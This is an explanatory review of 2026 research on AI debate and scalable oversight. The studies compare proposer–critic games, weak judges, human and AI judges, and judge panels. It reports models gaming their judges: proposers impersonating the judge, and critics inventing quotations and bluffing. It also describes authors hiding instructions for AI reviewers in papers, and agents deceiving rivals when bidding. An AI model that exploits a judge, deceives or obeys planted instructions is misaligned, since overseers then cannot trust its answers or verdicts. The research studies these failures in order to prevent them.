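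In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bidding against each other for business usually deceived without being told that they could. Giving them explicit permission made them deceive more but did not win them more business. These agents had not yet learned from earlier contests, so they may have been deceiving out of habit. Training would favour the deceptions that worked, as it did with Qwen's social media posts.

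Researchers who submit papers face a similar temptation when AI systems help to review them. They compete for acceptance but do not normally critique rival papers for the same reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records on the subject. Some public manuscripts contained hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers. Controlled studies have also shown that authors can raise an AI reviewer's opinion of a paper without improving its evidence, for example by repeatedly rewriting the paper in response to the reviewer's feedback.

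The survey acknowledges that a higher score after rewriting does not prove manipulation, because the new version may be clearer. A higher score from an AI reviewer also may not change a conference's decision. Hidden instructions are more clearly manipulation, since they give the reader no information about the research.

AI reviewers may also agree with one another too much. In a 2026 paper listed in the programme for ICML's *Oral 3E Peer Review & Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Pei, Koyejo and Hovy compared human and AI reviews and found a "hivemind effect" among the AI reviewers. If AI reviewers share the same biases, an author who has learned to please one can expect to please others, and adding more of them offers little protection against this.

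Conferences have responded with detection tools, limits on submissions and rules about the use of AI. Wang and colleagues found much less evidence on how authors adapt to these measures. In this contest, as on Arena, organisers have made most of the corrections. Rival authors have little to gain from reporting a trick that may have lost them only one place among thousands.

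## Training an opponent against a fixed judge

In 2026, three research teams reported using reinforcement learning to train AI systems that, unlike rival chatbots, could respond to each other's claims. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a critic largely kept the proposer from learning to exploit the judge, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In a concurrent experiment with smaller models, the proposer's answers improved, but the critic learned to pressure the judge into rejecting correct answers. Two Harvard researchers tried a more elaborate game, in which neither side learned much.

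### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Each problem has one correct final answer, so the researchers could measure how often the model was right. They did not use these answers in training, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model for matching them.

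The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. This setup imitates a future in which developers use an older model to judge a stronger new one. The judge's instructions told it to ignore persuasive language and, when there was a critic, warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. The judge saw both sides' finished responses but not their private reasoning.

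To detect exploitation, the researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction *a* of the right answers and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are right and *q* is the share that the judge accepts, the coefficient works out as

(*a* − *b*) × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)) ].

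A perfect judge has a coefficient of 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a coefficient of 0. Accuracy can hide the second judge's failure. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything is correct about 75% of the time, although its verdicts are almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as the sign of reward hacking.

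### What the proposer learned without a critic

When the proposer trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. The judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. After 30% of training, about 90% of the proposer's solutions contained comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent, and by 60% of training almost all did. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

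One problem concerns a boss who adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible orders for the letters typed after lunch. The proposer's answer, 128, counts only the orders that begin with letter 9. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it partway through the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704.

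After its solution, the proposer added a list of imaginary reactions in which the opponent could find no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The proposer called the case an "Easy win". The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer. The proposer probably imagined an opponent because its prompt told it to expect a critic, although none took part in these runs.

When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at exploiting the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge may make the same errors on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could teach a model habits that it uses everywhere.

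### What the critic changed

The table shows the proposer's highest accuracy on held-out problems, depending on where its reward came from.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy held steady |

Even without a critic, the proposer temporarily became better at the problems than the judge training it. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the remaining gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the answer key.

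The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic had raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The researchers consider it more important that accuracy lasted. Developers use a judge mainly when they have no answer key, and without one they cannot see when accuracy has peaked and stop training then. The critic also slowed training because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable.

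With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the impersonation trick, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic earned votes mostly by pointing out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. In one case, the proposer had to minimise an expression and based its answer on a lower bound that the expression could never reach. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge checked the point and rejected the answer.

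The critic also objected to ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. In another example, the critic claimed that a correct solution mishandled a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

The researchers compared versions of the two players from different stages of training and found that the critic stopped improving after roughly a quarter of it and the proposer after about 40%. They saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had warned of, in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies and start lying again.

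### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results come from runs that limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In the early runs without a limit, long critiques won on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every answer, a right answer gets the proposer hardly more reward than a wrong one, so training does little to favor right answers.

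The critic has an advantage over the proposer because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive criticism it hasn't seen. This pressure helps developers if it makes the proposer clearer and more careful, but not if the judge is swayed by length.

The limit applied only to the text the judge could see, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. Critiques over the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. The proposer's accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more bold text and sometimes dominated the game. The limit made the judge's bias towards length harder for the critic to exploit, but did not remove it. The researchers believe that exploitation by the critic is the default unless developers restrict the players in some way.

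Another of the researchers' tests helps to show whether the critic or the restriction protected the judge. They trained a proposer without a critic and made it write numbered steps, each with a length limit. Its accuracy peaked lower than the unrestricted proposer's and eventually fell faster, so this kind of limit was evidently not enough on its own. But the researchers did not test a cap on the length of the lone proposer's whole solution, which would have matched the limit on the critic more closely.

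The limit would probably do more harm outside mathematics. In mathematics, a critic can often identify the faulty step in a sentence or two, but it would need more room to show that a research report had ignored a relevant body of evidence.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems on its own, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

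The lone proposer exploited this judge quickly. Adding a critic helped keep the judge's verdicts informative and raised answer accuracy, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer improved both further. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as one trained with a critic and the normal judge. In early runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had brought no benefit, probably because that judge was already resisting exploitation well.

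The critic behaved much worse in front of the weak judge. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals for emphasis. Its valid points were usually about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed. In the longer game, the proposer used its rebuttal to make accusations against the critic, also in capitals.

But the judge focused more on the mathematics in this longer game. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra rounds, though they admit that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for. Even if both advocates exaggerate, they may still draw the judge's attention to the step they disagree about.

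### Instructions to lie and rewards for honesty

In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give a convincing but wrong answer. Early in training it obeyed, often clumsily. In one solution, it showed that none of the candidates it had tried worked, then gave 1024 as the answer. In another, it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it.

Training soon overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than hiding an error. Accuracy recovered to about the same peak as with ordinary instructions. As before, the version with a critic resisted exploitation for longer. The researchers call this a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to overcome than dishonest behaviour learned in earlier training.

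With the weak judge, they also tried telling both players to mislead. The proposer again learned to solve the problems despite this instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in an ordinary debate. But after training, the critic still invented arithmetic errors, and the judge still believed it.

Instructions to be honest had equally little effect on the critic. The standard prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and its behaviour was the same as under a prompt to attack every solution. When a solution is right, the critic can occasionally win votes by bluffing but never by conceding, so the reward favours bluffing.

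Rewarding honesty directly did not work well either. Critics rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. They had to support correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Attacking every solution and exploiting the judge's blind spots appears to be much easier to learn than persuading it of the truth.

### Comparing two answers side by side

Kenton and colleagues tested whether showing the judge a second answer could offer the benefits of competition without an aggressive critic. They gave the judge two of the proposer's solutions to the same problem. The one it preferred earned a reward of 1 and the other 0. They hoped a correct solution would make the errors in an incorrect one easier to see.

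Instead, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The judge often chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness, and direct comparison efficiently trained the proposer on those preferences. This was a preliminary test, and the researchers did not analyse which tricks the proposer learned.

El and Zou's experiment had no control in which the audience judged messages one at a time, and this test comes close to supplying one. In this test, adding a rival sped up exploitation when the rival could not comment on the other answer and slowed it when the rival could, as long as its comments were short.

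### Harsh critiques of correct answers

The concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss used a similar design. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder problems in MATH, a mathematics dataset. In one set of runs the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, and in another it was the Qwen model the debaters started from. The shorter game consisted of a solution and a critique. The longer one added a rebuttal by the proposer and then a final statement by the critic.

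With the weaker judge, answer accuracy improved most when the answer key set the rewards and least when the proposer faced the judge alone, with both debates in between. With the stronger judge, the differences largely disappeared. That judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that critics without such training help only when they recognise errors better than the judge does.

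Judge accuracy moved in the opposite direction. In the longer game with the weaker judge, it fell sharply after about 50 training steps because the judge had begun to reject many correct answers. The critic had learned to use emotive language to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. It also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct and then condemn it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on the stronger judge, but they took longer to do so.

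This evidence is weaker than DeepMind's because the published comparison comes from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the lone proposer's prompts. But the fall in judge accuracy had a visible cause in the transcripts and appeared with both judges.

The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected more of its correct answers, because the proposer learns from differences in reward. Its incentive to be right depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, which is *a* − *b* in the formula above. The table gives invented figures for a proposer that is right 90% of the time.

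| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 86% | 40 points |
| A critic attacks everything | 40% | 10% | 45% | 30 points |
| A lone proposer charms the judge | 98% | 90% | 89% | 8 points |

In the second row, the judge is usually wrong, but the proposer still has a strong incentive to solve the problem correctly. In the third row, the judge is more accurate than it was before training, yet correct answers earn hardly more reward than wrong ones. High judge accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for training a good proposer. The critic does serious damage when it pushes the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong answers towards zero, as apparently happened at DeepMind before the word limit.

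### Why the results differed

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, whereas their own model still had a good deal to learn. Difficulty also affects what the critic learns. If 95% of solutions are right, the critic has a real error to point out in only one debate out of 20, compared with one in four if 75% are right. In the other debates it can win only by misleading the judge, so training on easy problems gives it far more practice at that than at finding mistakes.

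The judges also differed in strength. DeepMind's normal judge could reason at length and check the critic's claims step by step. When the researchers took that ability away, unchecked bluffs could succeed, and their critic began to fabricate quotations and shout, much like the critic in the MATH experiment.

The two experiments set nearly opposite limits on length. DeepMind's critic could think privately without a tight limit but had at most 150 words to address the judge. In the MATH experiment, both the private reasoning and each public statement could run to 768 tokens, or about 550 words. Kenton and colleagues believe the MATH team restricted reasoning to make the problems harder for a model that had nearly mastered them. But compared with DeepMind's limits, these also gave the critic less room to look for a real error and more room to exaggerate one.

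Finally, the critic spoke last in the longer MATH debate, while DeepMind's longer debate ended with the proposer's rebuttal. Speaking last let the critic reverse its position without facing a reply. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the shorter game and the normal judge still held up.

Both teams compared a stronger judge with a weaker one, and DeepMind also ran debates with and without a word limit. But neither team tested all four differences in one set-up, so their relative importance is unknown. The teams' findings about critics are more alike than their headline results suggest, since both found that a critic with enough room to write learned to exploit the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* therefore describes debate as a promising way to train models but calls the exploitation of judges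 an open challenge.

### Whether the critic has to be trained too

If a trained critic tends to become a bully, developers might prefer an untrained one. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer.

Arcadia Alignment, a group that runs experiments on debate, found otherwise with a cheaper substitute for training. Its researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. They could then calculate what would happen if each side submitted whichever of several attempts was most likely to win the judge's vote. Choosing from more attempts imitates stronger training.

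Without a critic, selecting solutions that pleased the judge made answers to programming problems less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but it made no measurable difference whether the critic submitted an ordinary critique or the most effective of ten. Seeing a critique helped the judge on these problems, with no sign that the critic's efforts to win helped further.

The disagreement may come from how strongly the proposer was optimized against the critic. Choosing the best of 20 solutions is a much weaker test of a fixed critic than thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning, which can gradually find errors that the critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a better critic may help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. Its main analysis also covered just 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit. DeepMind's runs with frozen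 critics were preliminary, and the paper gives little detail about them.

Whether a fixed critic is enough matters for the comparison with markets. If it is, the correction comes from giving the judge better information, and developers could get it without rewarding anyone for winning. If the critic has to keep learning, some of the correction comes from rivalry, and developers have to accept or control the tricks that come with it.

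### A game that neither side learned to play

A dishonest debater may defeat even a skilled critic by splitting a claim into many smaller ones and hiding the error in a part that is too difficult for anyone to refute. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover–estimator debate* as a solution.

The prover makes a claim and divides it into subclaims. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and the prover chooses one to divide further, ideally the one the estimator has most misjudged. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a reliable checker to settle. The estimator only has to give suitably uncertain probabilities for the subclaims it cannot assess; it does not have to find the hidden error. In theory, if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and small changes in them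 do not overturn the main claim, an honest prover can expect a positive reward and a dishonest one a negative reward.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both players on questions about long reading passages. They started with a Llama model of one billion parameters and later tried versions with three and eight billion. Larger commercial models checked the final subclaims by majority vote. For each subclaim, the estimator paid a penalty of

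(*y* − *p*)²,

where *p* is its stated probability and *y* is 1 if the checker finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. An estimator that always says 50% pays 0.25 each time, and an accurate one pays less on average. The prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

Several parts of the game failed at once. The estimator's penalties fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%, even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, so checking them revealed little about the original answer. The checkers' verdicts were also noisy, which made it harder for either player to learn from them.

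The rewards of Guan and Hou's prover stayed negative or close to zero, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the original model. This suggests that the prover never learned to exploit much, although the paper's abstract describes players that settle into strategies exploiting the estimator's weaknesses. The other two teams did see successful exploitation.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way reinforcement learning works, and they argue that scale alone does not explain it. The evidence for this is limited. As they acknowledge, the models were very small, the debates were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. They also did not test the obfuscated arguments that the game was meant to prevent. Their experiment does establish that models may fail to learn from a reward for exposing errors. A prover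 that cannot yet divide a claim sensibly will seldom produce the behaviour that the game is meant to reward, so training has little chance to reinforce it.

### Removed from the proposer or moved to the critic

In DeepMind's main runs, the critic prevented the proposer's most blatant trick but developed some tricks of its own. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic used bold text and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, which they regard as an attempt to exploit the judge. Part of the exploitation had therefore moved from the proposer, whose answers developers keep, to the critic, whose output they discard.

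That trade-off is a good one if only the proposer's answers matter. Proposers became more accurate in the MATH experiment despite the spurious critiques, and DeepMind's proposer did about as well against a critic instructed to deceive. A false accusation can even help if the proposer learns from it to justify a step it would otherwise have skipped.

But critiques that make the judge reject everything stop the proposer from learning, and developers would struggle to notice this without an answer key. A critic's win rate alone also doesn't show whether it is finding more errors or has found a new way to fool the judge. Mathematics also gives a judge something definite to check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to distinguish from sound ones when a question has no objective answer.

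The experiments also didn't measure everything that users would want from the proposer. DeepMind's accuracy figures count only the final answer, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning scores the same as a sound solution. A proposer that faces false accusations might also learn to justify every trivial step and leave out reasonable but disputable judgments. This would do little harm in a mathematics solution, but it could make advice less useful.

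The critic's habits could also reach users more directly. In DeepMind's experiment, a single model played both roles, so it keeps what it learned from writing critiques even if the critiques are discarded after training. The same weights that produce the proposer's careful solution were also trained with rewards for making false accusations. Those habits might stay confined to the critic's prompt, or they might reappear when a user asks the model to review a colleague's work. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future research. Training a separate model for each role is an alternative, but it would double the memory needed for the weights.

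## Whether hearing both sides reduces a judge's bias

A critic that misleads the judge can still help train a careful proposer. But people may also use a debate to decide whether to accept an AI system's answer, and then the judge's accuracy is what matters. The experiments below do not train the debaters, and test whether hearing a second debater makes the judge more accurate.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), early studies led by Michael, Khan and Kenton in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training debaters to win made judges more accurate, but training lone advisers to persuade did not. But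 *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate had no consistent advantage over a judge answering alone when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. In most of these comparisons with consultancy, the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made it less reliable than a real chatbot that is mostly right. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also began with no strong opinion. Later studies tested advisers that were usually right and judges who already believed something.

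### People checking an answer they already trust

People who check an AI system's work often know what it answered and that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this knowledge affects their checking. They first reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a chatbot answered hard questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. People therefore seemed able to catch a chatbot's mistakes by cross-examining it.

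The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation. On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent fewer messages than people who ended up wrong, 4.5 on average against 5.6, and those who sent none did best. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. Suppose each question has two options, and a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the others, for a score of 70%. If the chatbot is also right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, the two together score

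40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%,

although the person has never had to assess an argument. The advantage disappears once the chatbot knows everything the person knows. The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, which scored 75% by itself. People who only talked to it scored 69%. Those who also read its arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from GPT-3.5's score. Reading both sides may have prevented some mistakes, but people would have done at least as well by accepting every answer GPT-3.5 gave.

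The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. Those who received the list scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time.

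Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Finding nothing against an answer is some reason to trust it, but people who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers. The increase therefore suggests *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The evidence is limited, however, because GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers in the experiment.

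GPT-4's list of points was a poor substitute for an opponent. Experts who examined the 12 wrong answers judged that only 39% of the points were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. GPT-4 had also made the mistakes itself and was not rewarded for exposing them. Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several turns, so their results show how strong a bias a critic would have to overcome, not that a critic would fail. Recchia also worked with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) on a paper about debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

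### People who begin with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For each subject, the researchers wrote one true and one false general belief. One of the false beliefs was that supersonic airliners never existed. About half of the human judges started with the false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a narrower question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported early research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

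The judges' accuracy on the narrower questions rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's low starting point exaggerates its improvement, since guessing at random after the debate would have raised accuracy by almost nine points. But another group, who read debates before discussing them together, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Although that gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, it suggests that the low starting point does not explain all of the debate group's improvement.

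Highly confident judges were also right more often. About 61% of people who had read a debate gave the right answer, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people grew more confident in both right and wrong answers.

One likely reason for the difference is that two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers, so the judges could not simply trust the AI. When judges know which answer came from the proposer, as in the proposer–critic game, they can still give it the benefit of the doubt.

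### AI judges with a false belief

The same study tested AI judges. Most already had many of the facts, so a debate gave them less new information. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it reduced that of Gemma, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers imitated biased judges by instructing models to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table gives the accuracy of three of these judges.

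| Judge | Instructed belief | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | False | 17% → 6% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 4% → 20% | not tested |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it started with. A debate always contains arguments for the judge's existing view, and a judge that gives those arguments more weight can become more certain of that view. A single adviser sometimes presented only the case against the judge's belief, which corrected some false beliefs but undermined a larger number of true ones.

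Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, so not all AI judges respond this way. The instructions may also explain part of the result. Each model was told to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept a false belief may only have been staying in character.

Debate can also replace one source of error with another. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on claims about Covid and climate change. Debate protected it better against a bad adviser, but its verdicts then depended partly on which debater spoke first.

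### Critics that recognise errors better than the judge

On tasks with checkable answers, whether a critic helps the judge seems to depend on the critic's ability. Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts after a debate with verdicts after an adviser had defended its own answer unopposed. They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Like the coefficient that Kenton and colleagues used, macro-F1 is low for a judge that accepts every answer. If 60% of answers are right, such a judge scores 37.5 out of 100.

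The last column shows how often, in the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the judges checked an answer themselves before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
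| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | None measurable | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | None measurable | 67% → 53% |

The range for the larger Qwen pair comes from using two versions of the judge's instructions. With the simpler version, the judge's verdicts were already better without a critic, so adding one helped less.

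In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly corrected the judge's tendency to accept an answer after hearing only the argument for it. Judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while their rate of rejecting right answers hardly changed. If the critic had only made judges stricter, they would also have rejected more right answers.

Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, even in the two pairings where the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it also recognised errors better than the judge did. In those cases, the judge's score rose to within three points of the critic's own. This is a large gain for a weak judge, but it also means the judge did not get far beyond the critic and probably inherited many of its errors.

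Having more participants did not explain the gain. On the programming tasks, a second independent adviser who defended its own answer was less effective than a useful critic. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal did not help.

An important objection is that this critic was hardly an opponent. It decided whether it agreed with the answer and then argued for its own view, and both sides could win. It was more like a second opinion than the critic in Irving and colleagues' game, which gains only when the proposer loses. Elasky and colleagues chose this design partly so that neither side had to defend a position it had judged false. But a critic trained only to win votes will seldom concede, as the DeepMind experiment found, so it may help a judge less than a critic that is free to agree.

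### Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments

Arcadia Alignment, which selected the most persuasive of many attempts as a substitute for training, used critics that had to attack every answer. If its researchers rank *N* solutions from worst to best in the judge's eyes and keep the best of *n* random draws, the chance of choosing the solution with rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

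With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2% chance of being selected in one draw and an 18% chance in the best of ten. This method does not change the model, so it cannot show whether a trick learned on one question would spread to others, as happened in the DeepMind experiment.

The effect depended on the task. Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval made programs less accurate but raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 points, so the judge's preferences were a useful guide for the puzzles. Adding a critic helped with both programs and formal mathematical proofs. Letting the proposer rebut the critic raised accuracy further on the puzzles and programs but lowered it on the proofs.

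Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, possibly because their critic could agree with a right answer, while Arcadia Alignment's critic had to invent an objection, which gave the proposer something to correct. The studies also differ in that Elasky and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts, while Arcadia Alignment scored the solutions those verdicts selected.

In the programming debates, the most persuasive critiques gave a specific case in which the program failed. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a branching path. For a walk starting at the centre of a three-point path, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula had matched by accident, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic said the true answer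 was 4 and called the formula definitively broken, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The true answer is 5. The first step reaches one endpoint, and reaching the other takes four more on average. The formula was wrong, but so was the counterexample that convinced the judge. This judge had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so it had little chance to check the arithmetic. The critics couldn't reason privately either, and often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which may have made the judge doubt the real one.

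### When the judges debate one another

Developers sometimes ask several AI judges to discuss a verdict, hoping they will correct one another's biases. This kind of debate is different because the systems being judged take no part. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model scored two answers and a second model, encouraged to disagree, criticised its judgment. The first then kept or revised its verdict, and the two continued for three rounds.

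Ma and colleagues tested for bias by changing something that should not affect which answer is better and recording how often the verdict stayed the same. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3 with a copy of itself as critic.

| Change | Same verdict, judging alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 82% | 72% | 72% |
| Lengthening one answer without improving it | 75% | 69% | 70% |
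| Saying that most people prefer one answer | 75% | 72% | 72% |
| Asking the judges to reason before comparing | 88% | 76% | 72% |

Consistency fell in the first round for every pair of models that the researchers tested, and further discussion did not reliably restore it. They conclude that debate amplifies bias. But their measure counts changed verdicts in either direction, so consistency would also fall if a critic that tends to disagree made verdicts more erratic. Erratic verdicts would still be a problem for anyone relying on them, but they would not show a stronger preference for long answers or for the answer in first place.

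*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides stronger evidence that discussion spreads errors, as it recorded who changed their mind. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched sides 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Judges who alone had the right answer switched more often than judges who alone had a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, but those judges were also instructed to have different personalities, so the choice of models may not be the only reason.

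Hearing several opinions need not have this effect. Ma and colleagues also gave a final judge the verdicts of judges who had not spoken to each other. The final judge's consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's.

### What the critic has to know

Hearing from a critic was most effective at reducing a judge's readiness to accept a one-sided case, provided the critic could recognise errors the judge would miss. Its effect on existing beliefs was less reliable. People with false beliefs improved somewhat, but some AI judges became more attached to theirs. Biases towards an answer's position or length did not shrink when ordinary AI judges criticised one another, and may have grown.

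This pattern makes sense if a critic helps by supplying something the judge lacks. A failed test case gives the judge a reason to reject a program, even if the judge favors confident answers. But a critic that shares the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first is unlikely to notice that the order has influenced the verdict. A critic can have this bias even if it is good at the task and understands both answers.

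Ma and colleagues tested this more directly with a critic modified to remove its bias towards an answer's position. GPT-4o mini, judging alone, gave the same verdict 79% of the time when the answers swapped places. After three rounds with a critic, the figure was 65% if the critic was a copy of itself, 77% if it was an ordinary Llama model, and 83% if it was the unbiased critic. The unbiased critic helped much less when Llama was the judge. Llama's consistency rose from 81% to 82% on one set of questions and fell from 82% to 79% on another, though it fell much further on both when the critic was a copy of itself.

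## Changing the judge or the rules of the contest

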